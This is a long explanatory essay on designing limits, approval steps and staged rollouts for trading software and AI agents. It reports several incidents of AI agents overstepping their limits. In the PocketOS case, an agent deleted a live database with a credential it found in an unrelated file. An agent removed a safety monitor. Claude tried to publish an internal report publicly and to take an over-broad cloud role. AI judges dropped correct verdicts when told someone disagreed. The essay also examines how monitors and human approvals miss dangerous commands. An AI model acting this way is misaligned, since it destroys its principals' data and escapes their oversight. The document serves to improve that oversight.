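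The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers orders whether a trader types them or a computer generates them. It also covers market makers' quotes, so all 2,400 of the options trader's quotes need checks. The staff don't prescribe a dollar amount, but a broker must be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the threshold is still appropriate. The rule doesn't cover futures, so it would not have applied to the program that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts in the flash crash. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, over the runaway orders of 2012.

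The detailed European standards come under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. An order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it. This matters for any running total, because if the software counted only completed purchases, two agents could both spend the same last $100 of a budget. After a set number of repeated automatic executions, the system must also switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

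A companion standard in the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires exchanges to run their own price, value and volume limits. An order that gets past a firm's limits is therefore checked against a second set that the firm can't change.

After the May 2022 crash, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed firms' limits. Its non-binding guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A block that a trader or trading desk can override isn't a hard block. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Firms must apply value and volume limits to both, and check the running total of the child orders in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

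ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to dismiss a soft block's warning, such as retyping the order details. Retyping the quantity might have helped the Citigroup trader notice which field it was in. Several soft blocks in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

ESMA considers trading algorithmic, and so subject to these rules, if software determines the timing, price or quantity of an order, even when a trader approves each order before it is sent. Software that only points out an opportunity doesn't make the trading algorithmic, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. An AI agent that fills in a price and quantity for a trader to approve therefore seems to need hard limits.

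ESMA also notes that some firms use newer kinds of AI, including generative models, to produce signals that conventional trading software then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. These firms should base their limits on the full range of possible signals, rather than on past orders alone, because an AI model may produce a signal that never appeared in testing.

Limits are now standard practice, but responsibility for them is less settled. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that all the firms had pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for these controls.

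### Why a written instruction is only a soft limit

AI agents now need similar limits, and people most commonly set them by writing them in the instructions. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop receives a valid access token, a digital pass that the person may have approved weeks earlier, and completes the sale. Only the company that provides the agent has the instruction not to buy, so the shop cannot check the purchase against it.

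A model receives its instructions as text and chooses each action based on them, the web pages it reads and the results of its earlier steps. A clear instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but can't make it impossible. The model may misunderstand the instruction, give it too little weight late in a long task, or read a web page that someone wrote to mislead it. If an agent breaks a rule in one action out of 10,000, the 30,000 commands from the earlier example would include about three violations.

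An instruction is in one way even weaker than Citigroup's soft limits, because the agent can break it without anyone seeing a warning. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent can plan within a budget it has been given, and because some limits, such as "don't annoy the supplier", are too vague for a program to check.

### How to enforce a limit outside the model

To make the limit hard, a separate program has to stand between the agent and whatever it acts on. This program, often called a gateway, works like this:

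1. The agent asks for an action, such as paying $400 to a supplier.
2. The gateway compares the request with rules that people have written, including any running totals.
3. If the rules allow the payment, the gateway makes it, using a password that the agent never sees. Otherwise, it refuses and tells the agent why.

AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends this arrangement for agents that run on Amazon's cloud service, with the gateway enforcing the rules before the agent can act. The agent must also have no way to edit the rules or switch off the gateway, which is a realistic concern given OpenAI's account of an agent that removed a safety monitor.

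Restricting what an agent's account can access is safer than banning particular commands. If a rule blocks the "delete" command, an agent may still write a short script that empties the same files. If its account can only read those files, the agent can't damage them in any way.

Payments suit hard limits well because banks and card companies already enforce them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues for giving agents restricted funds rather than access to company bank accounts. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes new cards for agents, some limited to a single transaction and others to a recurring budget. It warns that an agent can stay within the card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) notes that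 someone who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The budget wouldn't prevent a non-refundable booking on the wrong dates, for example.

The slicing problem also applies to spending limits. In August 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced digital wallets with spending controls for agents. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the controls apply to single payments and leave sequences of payments to the application that uses the wallet. With a limit of $50 per payment, an agent could spend $10,000 in 200 payments unless the application limits the total.

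Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's limits in tamper-evident, signed digital documents called mandates. An "open" mandate sets limits, such as a budget and permitted payment methods, before the agent starts. Once the agent has chosen a purchase, a "closed" mandate authorises that exact checkout or amount. The shop receives the mandate for the goods, and the payment companies receive the one for the payment. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets secure sign-in standards.

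A mandate could make the limit on the shirt purchase visible to systems outside the agent's provider. In Fortune, Aashis Luitel suggests translating the request into terms that other systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these terms before the agent began. But a mandate becomes a hard limit only if the shop or the payment company refuses purchases that don't match it, because a shop that still accepts the old access token would sell the shirt.

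### How large a limit should be

The size of a limit follows from the largest loss the firm can tolerate:

limit = largest tolerable loss ÷ worst plausible loss per unit

On the options desk, the firm can rank settings by the cost of a two-point error in the volatility estimate, which is $40 per contract. Hard limits should be based on rarer, larger errors. A ten-point error would cost about $200 per contract, so if the firm can bear a loss of $200,000, the desk should be able to trade at most 1,000 contracts on one estimate before someone confirms it. A limit based on the two-point error would allow 5,000 contracts, and a ten-point error could then cost $1 million.

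Citigroup lost $48 million on sales of $1.4 billion from a basket of shares, or about 3.4%. At that rough rate, a mistaken basket just under the $4 billion limit would cost about $137 million if the software sold all of it. A firm that wanted to lose no more than $10 million would need a limit of about $290 million. The actual percentage depends on the market and the speed of the sale, and probably rises with order size, since larger sales push prices down further.

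A limit on pace helps if people notice mistakes quickly. At 50 contracts a minute, the options desk would reach its total limit of 1,000 contracts in 20 minutes. If staff usually spot a bad estimate within 10 minutes, the pace limit keeps the damage to 500 contracts. If they need an hour, the desk will reach the total limit before they notice, so only the total limit protects the firm.

The desk should state this limit as a number of contracts rather than as estimated dollars at risk, because the dollar estimate depends on the same volatility figure.

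When several agents share a budget, the manager can give each one a fixed part or let them all draw on one total. Fixed parts stop a single faulty agent from spending everything, but some agents will run out while others have money left. A shared total with a smaller cap on each agent is a reasonable compromise. For 20 agents and $1,000, the cap might be $150 each.

### What it costs to block legitimate actions

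Lower limits stop more mistakes but also more good work. For example, a company might have an AI agent that buys supplies and a manager who can release a blocked purchase at a cost of about $10 in time. A $2,000 limit might block 50 legitimate purchases a year, and a $500 limit might block 400. Releasing the extra 350 would cost about $3,500 a year. If a wrong purchase between $500 and $2,000 loses $1,000 on average, the lower limit is worth having when it prevents at least four a year.

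The MiFID II standards provide a way for a firm to send an order that its limits have blocked. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows an exception only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot override the limit alone. ESMA also expects firms to record how often each limit takes effect and to use those figures when they revise it. A limit that blocks legitimate orders every day is probably too low, and staff will be tempted to find ways around it.

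A block can sometimes cause much more harm than a delay. The PRA's notice describes an earlier case at Citigroup, in May 2018, when a client wanted to move its shares there from another bank. This required Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and entered an order for the first 2,000,000 shares in the closing auction with no price limit. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system had not shown that the two orders were linked. When actions depend on each other, the software should block or release them as a group.

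## How to decide which single actions need approval

Hard limits suit actions that should never happen. Many other actions, such as deleting a database, are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. A firm can require a person to approve these before the software acts. People can review only so many actions carefully, so the firm has to choose which ones need approval.

### How many actions a person can review

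Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 42 hours, or the full working day of more than five people. Reviewing the riskiest 1% for five minutes each would take about 4 hours, which one person can manage.

That person needs the spare time, because requests don't arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

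wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the working day that the reviewer spends on reviews. With 50 five-minute reviews in an eight-hour day, u is 52% and the average wait is about 5 minutes. With 90 reviews, u is 94% and the average wait is 75 minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude's sessions already spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond.

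According to the same report, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, people would need about two years to review them at that pace. This backlog doesn't delay the agents, because people review the records after the agents have acted. If agents had to wait for approval, a backlog would stop their work, and people would be tempted to clear it by clicking through the requests faster.

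### Why reviewing actions one by one misses a shared error

Suppose an online shop asks agents to convert 5,000 prices from pounds to dollars, and the instruction contains last year's exchange rate, which is now 5% too low. Every price will be off by the same percentage, so a reviewer would learn no more about the exchange rate from reading all 5,000 than from reading one. But if an agent drops a decimal point and prices a $45 lamp at $4,500, a reviewer will probably notice, because that price looks wrong next to the others.

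The shop should therefore ask a person to approve the conversion rule before the agents start. The request could show the exchange rate, a few worked examples and today's rate from a bank. The bank's rate matters most, because the person can't find the mistake by looking only at the agents' prices. After that, the shop needs approval only for prices that differ from the rest or would be costly to get wrong.

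### How people respond to permission requests

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

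A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

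Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an AI model called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky and decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. And since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, we would also need to know how many safe commands this one would have blocked in the study, which the announcement doesn't report.

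Many users had already stopped reviewing each command. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Experienced users seem to replace approvals with interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people's habits changed as they used Claude Code more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%, Resilient Cyber reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one user message), compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. Part of this increase may simply result from turning approvals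 off, since users then have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command they could otherwise have refused.

These figures come from one company and mostly describe programmers who use one product. They show that its users accept nearly every request and that habits differ with experience, but not how an accountant would review payments or whether the interruptions caught real mistakes. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have behaved differently from the start. Anthropic also notes, in The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product asked for approval by default, so some of the change may reflect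 people adjusting the settings to their taste as they got to know it.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents run longer. Still, one comparison in its data can help decide where to put approvals. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests for single actions. A rejected plan is not always dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach, but people evidently read plans and disagree with them.

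### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue is only part of the problem. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. To do this well, they must remember the agent's plan and past actions, and follow long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Under that load, people take shortcuts. They may accept a suggestion because it came from a machine, or assume code is correct because it passed its tests.

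The paper then argues that long use makes the problem worse, since people who rarely do the work themselves lose some of the skill they need to judge it. Careless approvals may also affect future models, because developers often train models on human feedback, and training can reinforce bad actions that people approved without noticing.

This position paper takes much of its evidence from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots and developers' own accounts of their work. It makes a strong case that a person's presence doesn't guarantee useful oversight, but it doesn't establish how quickly supervision deteriorates or whether a well-designed approval system could prevent the deterioration.

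Systems could ask for approval less often and choose the moments better. A reviewer with 15 requests a day has time to investigate each one, and is more likely to examine a request carefully if most of the others deserved it too. The testers' falling refusal rate supports this. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, recommending "strategic points of friction" along with staff rotation and training in recognising fatigue.

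But asking less often doesn't address the other half of their argument. Someone the agent consults twice a day may be attentive but have little idea what it has been doing. Reading the plan at the start and reviewing finished work in larger pieces both help, because they give the person some context before an urgent request arrives.

Whether fewer reviews catch more mistakes depends on how well the firm picks them. Let q be the share of harmful actions that the firm's sorting sends to a person, and c the chance that the person catches one. Fewer reviews catch more if

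q × c (careful review) > c (quick review of everything)

If quick reviewers catch 5%, like the tired testers, and careful ones catch 50%, the sorting needs to pick out only a little over 10% of the harmful actions to do better than quick review of everything. The 50% is an assumption, and a firm would have to measure its own figure. It could add requests to the queue that look harmful but would do no harm if approved. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted requests, the best estimate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The rate in ordinary work might also be lower, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

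### An experiment on experts' choices

Even a careful reviewer may adopt the agent's preferences without noticing. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each worked with Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme or close it.

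Participants made four choices about the analysis before making a recommendation. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could study all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme. Both options were defensible each time. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) reports that a coin flip determined which option each participant's agent would favour, and another determined which final recommendation it would favour. Participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

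On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. People who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and less certain (p = 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). But the four earlier preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this prediction analysis in advance. They registered their main analysis plan after 17 participants had started, which is later than ideal.

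Neither option in this trial was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that serious flaws appeared in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The experts therefore had good reason to use the agent. The trial suggests that a signature at the end is weak evidence that a person made the choices leading up to it, though it didn't measure whether the experts would have caught a harmful suggestion.

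In the trial, a coin flip decided which way each participant was steered. A real product may steer every user the same way, so a thousand analysts could make the same choice and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. An approval form can do the same for the few decisions where the person's own judgement matters most.

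### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ran in Cursor, a programming tool. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't work.

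The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, roughly the cloud equivalent of a hard disk. It searched for a way to do it and found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage the company's web addresses, but Railway, the cloud provider, accepted it for almost any action in the account, including deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume with one command. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the backups with it, so both disappeared within seconds.

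The newest separate copy was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings, so Crane's team began to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed the part of its system that had deleted it immediately, so deletions there now take effect after a delay.

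An approval step might have prevented the loss, but only if the request made clear that the volume held live customer data and that deleting it would also delete the backups. A programmer who saw only the command, with the volume's long identification code, could easily have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that it affected only the test system. Even with a clear request, a tired user might have clicked "accept".

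A narrower credential would have been more reliable. If the token had only allowed the agent to manage web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion even if the agent was confident and its user wasn't paying attention. With separate backups, PocketOS could have restored recent data after the deletion and lost perhaps a few hours of work. Those backups would also have protected it if a person had made the same mistake. A firm in this position should probably fix the credential and the backups first, then require approval for any actions that are still irreversible.

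### How to sort the actions

A person's review is worth its cost if

p × L × c > cost of the review

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is again the chance that the reviewer catches it. If a review costs $5 in time and c is 50%, then p × L must be more than $10. A deletion that could cost $100,000 deserves a review if the chance of a mistake is greater than one in 10,000. An edit that takes $5 of work to redo never does. The cost should include any delay, as well as the attention that each extra request takes away from the others.

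Nobody can estimate p and L for every action, but four questions pick out most of the actions for which p × L is high:

1. Can someone undo the action completely, and soon enough? A backup counts only if the firm has tried restoring it. If the answer is no and the loss would be more than trivial, a person should approve the action.
2. Does it reach outside the organisation? Payments, messages to customers and published files belong here, because outsiders may act on them before the firm can correct a mistake. A person should approve these unless they are routine, such as a regular payment of the usual amount to a known supplier.
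3. How large is it? The firm should count money, records and people affected, and add up related actions so that an agent can't avoid review by working in small pieces. Above a chosen size, a person approves.
4. Is it new? Examples are a first payment to a supplier, an unfamiliar tool or a credential that nobody gave the agent for this task. A person approves until the firm has enough experience with that kind of action.

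If none of these questions raises a concern, the action can go ahead, and the software records it. Borderline cases can go to an automated reviewer first.

For the last question, a statistical rule of thumb helps decide how much experience is enough. If n similar actions have gone ahead without a fault, we can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3/n. If a fault would cost $200, then with the review costs above, approval stops being worthwhile once p is below 5%. Because 3/60 is 5%, 60 faultless actions are enough to support dropping approval. The rule assumes that later actions resemble the earlier ones and that someone would have noticed a fault.

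Auto mode in Claude Code does some of this sorting. According to Anthropic's documentation, its classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A firm can also write "ask" rules for actions that always need a person's approval, and Claude Code applies these before it runs the classifier.

Three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic illustrate the questions. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 pods, units that run programs on a cluster of computers. In the third, someone asked for permission to read billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control over the cloud account. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live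 systems.

### What the approver needs to see

An approval request should state the action's effect before its technical details. For PocketOS, a good request would have read: "Permanently delete the live customer database and all its backups, using a credential created for managing web addresses." The reviewer could have refused that in a few seconds.

The agent can't be the only source of this description, because it may be wrong about what it is doing. The software that displays the request should check with the hosting service what the volume contains, whether the system is live and whether a separate backup exists. If it can't get this information, it should display that at the top of the request and not offer an "accept" button. One clear sentence is better than a long list of warnings like the one the Citigroup trader dismissed.

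The approver also needs the original instruction, the agent's reason for the action, the amount of money or number of records involved, and the running total for the task. For a batch, the request should show the rule, a few ordinary examples and the most unusual ones. Approval should cover only what the person saw. If the agent changes the recipient or adds another 500 records, it has to ask again.

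Refusing or amending a request should be as easy as accepting it. A reviewer who suspects a problem but would need an hour to explain it may let the action through.

### What happens if nobody answers

An irreversible action should go ahead only if someone approves it. Until then, the software holds the action, and the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it. If nobody replies within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes for urgent work, the request goes to a second person who has the knowledge and authority to answer. If that person doesn't reply either, the request expires, because an action that made sense on Monday may no longer make sense on Thursday if prices or files have changed.

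The agent must not try to work around the delay, as it might with a banned command. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors generally block one action at a time, which leaves agents free to keep looking for workarounds. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a person at least finds out that the agent keeps getting blocked.

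For easily reversible actions, the firm can treat silence as approval. The agent announces what it plans to do, waits ten minutes and proceeds unless someone objects. This is the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it works only if someone is likely to see the announcement.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent suspects that a thief is using a customer's account, waiting until morning could let the thief empty it. The firm should decide in advance on a temporary action the agent may take alone, such as freezing payments for 12 hours, and leave the decision to close the account to a person.

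### Automated reviewers and their correlated mistakes

An automated reviewer can check all 5,000 actions without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But a reviewer built from the same model as the agent can make the same errors, as can agents that vote on an answer.

If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful actions, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, then the share that both miss is

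m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of cases and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss the same case 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 3.7%, nearly four times as often. A firm that multiplies the two miss rates will therefore overestimate its safety when the misses are positively correlated.

People and software can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. Six is a small number, but the shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce. Adding a quick human check after the classifier would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

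Automated reviewers can also abandon correct verdicts when told that someone else disagrees. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how AI models that judge whether an agent has completed its task respond to an earlier opinion that contradicts their verdict. On one set of database tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 29 of the 61 verdicts it had originally got right. Another model abandoned only 10 of 97 on a set of file tasks, so the weakness varies a lot. The effect appeared even when the opinion came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

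It therefore makes sense for each reviewer to reach a verdict before seeing any other reviewer's. Using different models helps somewhat, but giving the reviewers different information helps more. For example, one reviewer could read the proposed command while an ordinary program checks whether the target is live and has a separate backup. Persuasion can't change the program's result, and the check doesn't rely on the agent's guesses about which system it is working on.

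### One day of a coding agent's actions

Suppose a software company uses the procedure to sort 5,000 actions by a coding agent. The agent works on a separate copy of the code, and its account can't delete live data.

| Actions | Number | Decision | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, searching and running tests | 4,150 | Go ahead | None |
| Editing the separate copy of the code | 760 | Go ahead | None |
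| Changing the test database | 28 | Go ahead after an automatic backup | None |
| Installing software from the company's approved list | 46 | Go ahead | None |
| Installing other software | 4 | Person approves, because it is new and comes from outside | 20 minutes |
| Adding finished changes to the main program | 9 | Person approves, because customers will use them | 180 minutes |
| Changing the live database | 2 | Person approves after a trial on a copy | 30 minutes |
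| Sending a message to 3,000 customers | 1 | Person approves the text and the list of recipients | 10 minutes |

The reviewer also spends ten minutes on the agent's plan before work starts. The total is 250 minutes, the same as reviewing the riskiest 1% of actions at five minutes each, but the reviewer makes 17 decisions instead of 50. The reviewer spends most of that time on the nine finished changes. These contain nearly all of the 760 edits, and the reviewer can judge their combined effect.

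The plan is the best place to catch an error that many actions would repeat. Suppose the plan is to store all dates in US format, although half the company's customers are in Europe. A reviewer can spot the problem in one line of the plan, before the agent makes any of the 760 edits.

A password for the test database stops working, and the agent finds another credential in an old file. Nobody gave the agent that credential for this task, so under the fourth question a person has to approve its use, even though using it might look like a small technical step. The reviewer is in a meeting and doesn't answer, so the agent leaves the credential alone and works on the next item in the plan. Half an hour later, the request goes to a colleague, who issues a new password that works only on the test database.

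## How to control changes to a setting

In that day's work, four software installations needed approval because the packages weren't on the company's approved list. Anyone who can edit the list can add the four packages, and the installations will then go ahead without review.

Anyone who can change a setting controls it. On the options desk, the trader is supposed to control the gap between the desk's volatility estimate and the market's. But if that number is in a file that thirty people can edit, any of them could raise it from two points to four and alter every later quote, without anyone approving a trade.

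### Two Sigma's unlocked parameters

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses computer models to forecast the prices of shares and other assets. In January 2025 the SEC published an order settling charges against the firm. Two Sigma had locked the code of its approved models, so the people who built them could not change it. But the code read some of its parameters from a separate database, which many employees could edit. Employees had warned about this in 2019.

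Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller changed parameters in 14 live models. These parameters controlled decorrelation, which removes the part of a model's forecast that repeats what other models already predict. Two Sigma's exact formula isn't public, but a simple version shows the idea. If f is the existing models' forecast for a share and g is the new model's, the firm uses

g − d × β × f

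where β measures how much g usually moves when f moves by one unit. Setting d to 1 removes the whole overlap, and setting it to 0 removes none.

Suppose f is 2%, g is 3%, β is 1 and the firm adds its forecasts. If d is 1, the new model contributes 1% and the total is 3%. If d is 0, the total is 5%, so the firm counts the same evidence twice and buys far too much of the share.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises a later lawsuit against the modeller, Jian Wu. The suit alleges that the changes made Wu's models effectively copy other Two Sigma models' forecasts, while Wu presented the models as unique. As a result, the firm traded in different amounts and concentrations than it intended.

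Some funds ended up more than $400 million better off and others about $165 million worse off. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. Since the gains were larger than the losses, a manager who watched only total profit would have seen no reason to worry. Stempel reported for Reuters that the scheme began to be uncovered in 2023, when employees noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than they expected.

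In 2022, before anyone noticed the altered models, Two Sigma tried to tighten control by routing parameter changes through tickets, which are written requests to the engineering staff. But the engineers applied the changes without reviewing them. Although a ticket leaves a record and involves a second person, an engineer who reads "change 0.9 to 0.1" can't tell whether the new number is sensible. A real review would have needed someone who understood decorrelation, had no stake in Wu's bonus, and could see how closely the model matched the others before and after the change.

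In September 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan brought a criminal case against Wu, which it described in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*. Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, received about $23 million in inflated pay, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm found out. They described Wu as a fugitive, who reportedly returned to China in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025). These remain allegations, and there seem to have been no reports of an arrest, a plea or a judgment by early December 2026.

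Wu has blamed the firm. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) quotes a filing in which he attributed the "inadequacy of Two Sigma's controls" to the feud between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. His claim doesn't rebut the fraud charge, but the SEC's order supports his complaint about the controls.

### What a staged rollout saves

Reviewers won't catch every honest mistake. A staged rollout limits the damage from the ones they miss by applying a changed setting to a small share of actions first and extending it to more only if the results are acceptable.

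Suppose a faulty setting affects 100,000 actions a day and loses a company $10 on each. The company would lose $1 million in a day if it applied the setting to every action, but only $10,000 if it first tried the setting on 1% of them and found the fault that day.

The saving depends heavily on finding the fault. Let s be the share of actions in the first stage and d the chance of noticing the fault during that stage. If the company then applies the setting everywhere, the expected loss is

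$1,000,000 × (s + (1 − d)(1 − s))

When s is 1% and d is 90%, this comes to $109,000. Halving the size of the first stage would save only $4,500, but raising d to 95% would save $49,500. A company should therefore make the first stage large and long enough for a fault to show, even though each fault caught there will then cost more.

If the company adds a middle stage, going from 1% to 10% and then to 100%, and has a 90% chance of catching the fault at each of the first two stages, the expected loss falls to $28,000. This assumes that the second stage can catch what the first one missed. If both rely on a measure that the fault doesn't affect, the second stage will miss it too.

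### Google staged the code but not the data

Google Cloud's Service Control program checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. It crashed around the world on June 12, 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report, which traces the outage to two changes made two weeks apart.

On May 29, Google added a feature to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code contained a fault, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the rollout, so the rollout showed no problem in any region. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Because Google manages quotas globally, the database copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

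Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new feature had an off switch, which they finished applying everywhere within 40 minutes. In one of the largest regions, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many restarting programs overloaded the database they all needed.

The careful rollout in May had given Google very little information, because a stage tests a change only if the actions in that stage use what changed. Google has since promised to spread such data gradually, even when the business wants it everywhere at once, and to keep new features in critical programs switched off by default.

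### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a similar failure that November. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its software queried a database every five minutes to build a file for detecting bots, then sent the file to its whole network. On November 18, engineers were changing the database's permissions, which made the query return duplicate entries. The file grew past a built-in limit of 200 entries, and the software that read it crashed.

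The engineers were applying the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but the file built from the database still went to the whole network at once. The network received a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database answered the query, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. This made the cause harder to find, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The worst of the outage lasted about three hours. To stage a change properly, a company also has to stage the release of everything that software builds from it.

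The software detected a file that exceeded the limit of 200 entries, but it had no instructions for what to do next. It could have kept using the previous file.

A second outage followed on December 5, while Cloudflare was still working on its fixes. Engineers were rolling out a security change in stages when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off through a system that reached every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), this exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. The engineers had skipped staging for a change they thought was harmless. If people can exempt a change from staging because it looks trivial, somebody should check the exemption.

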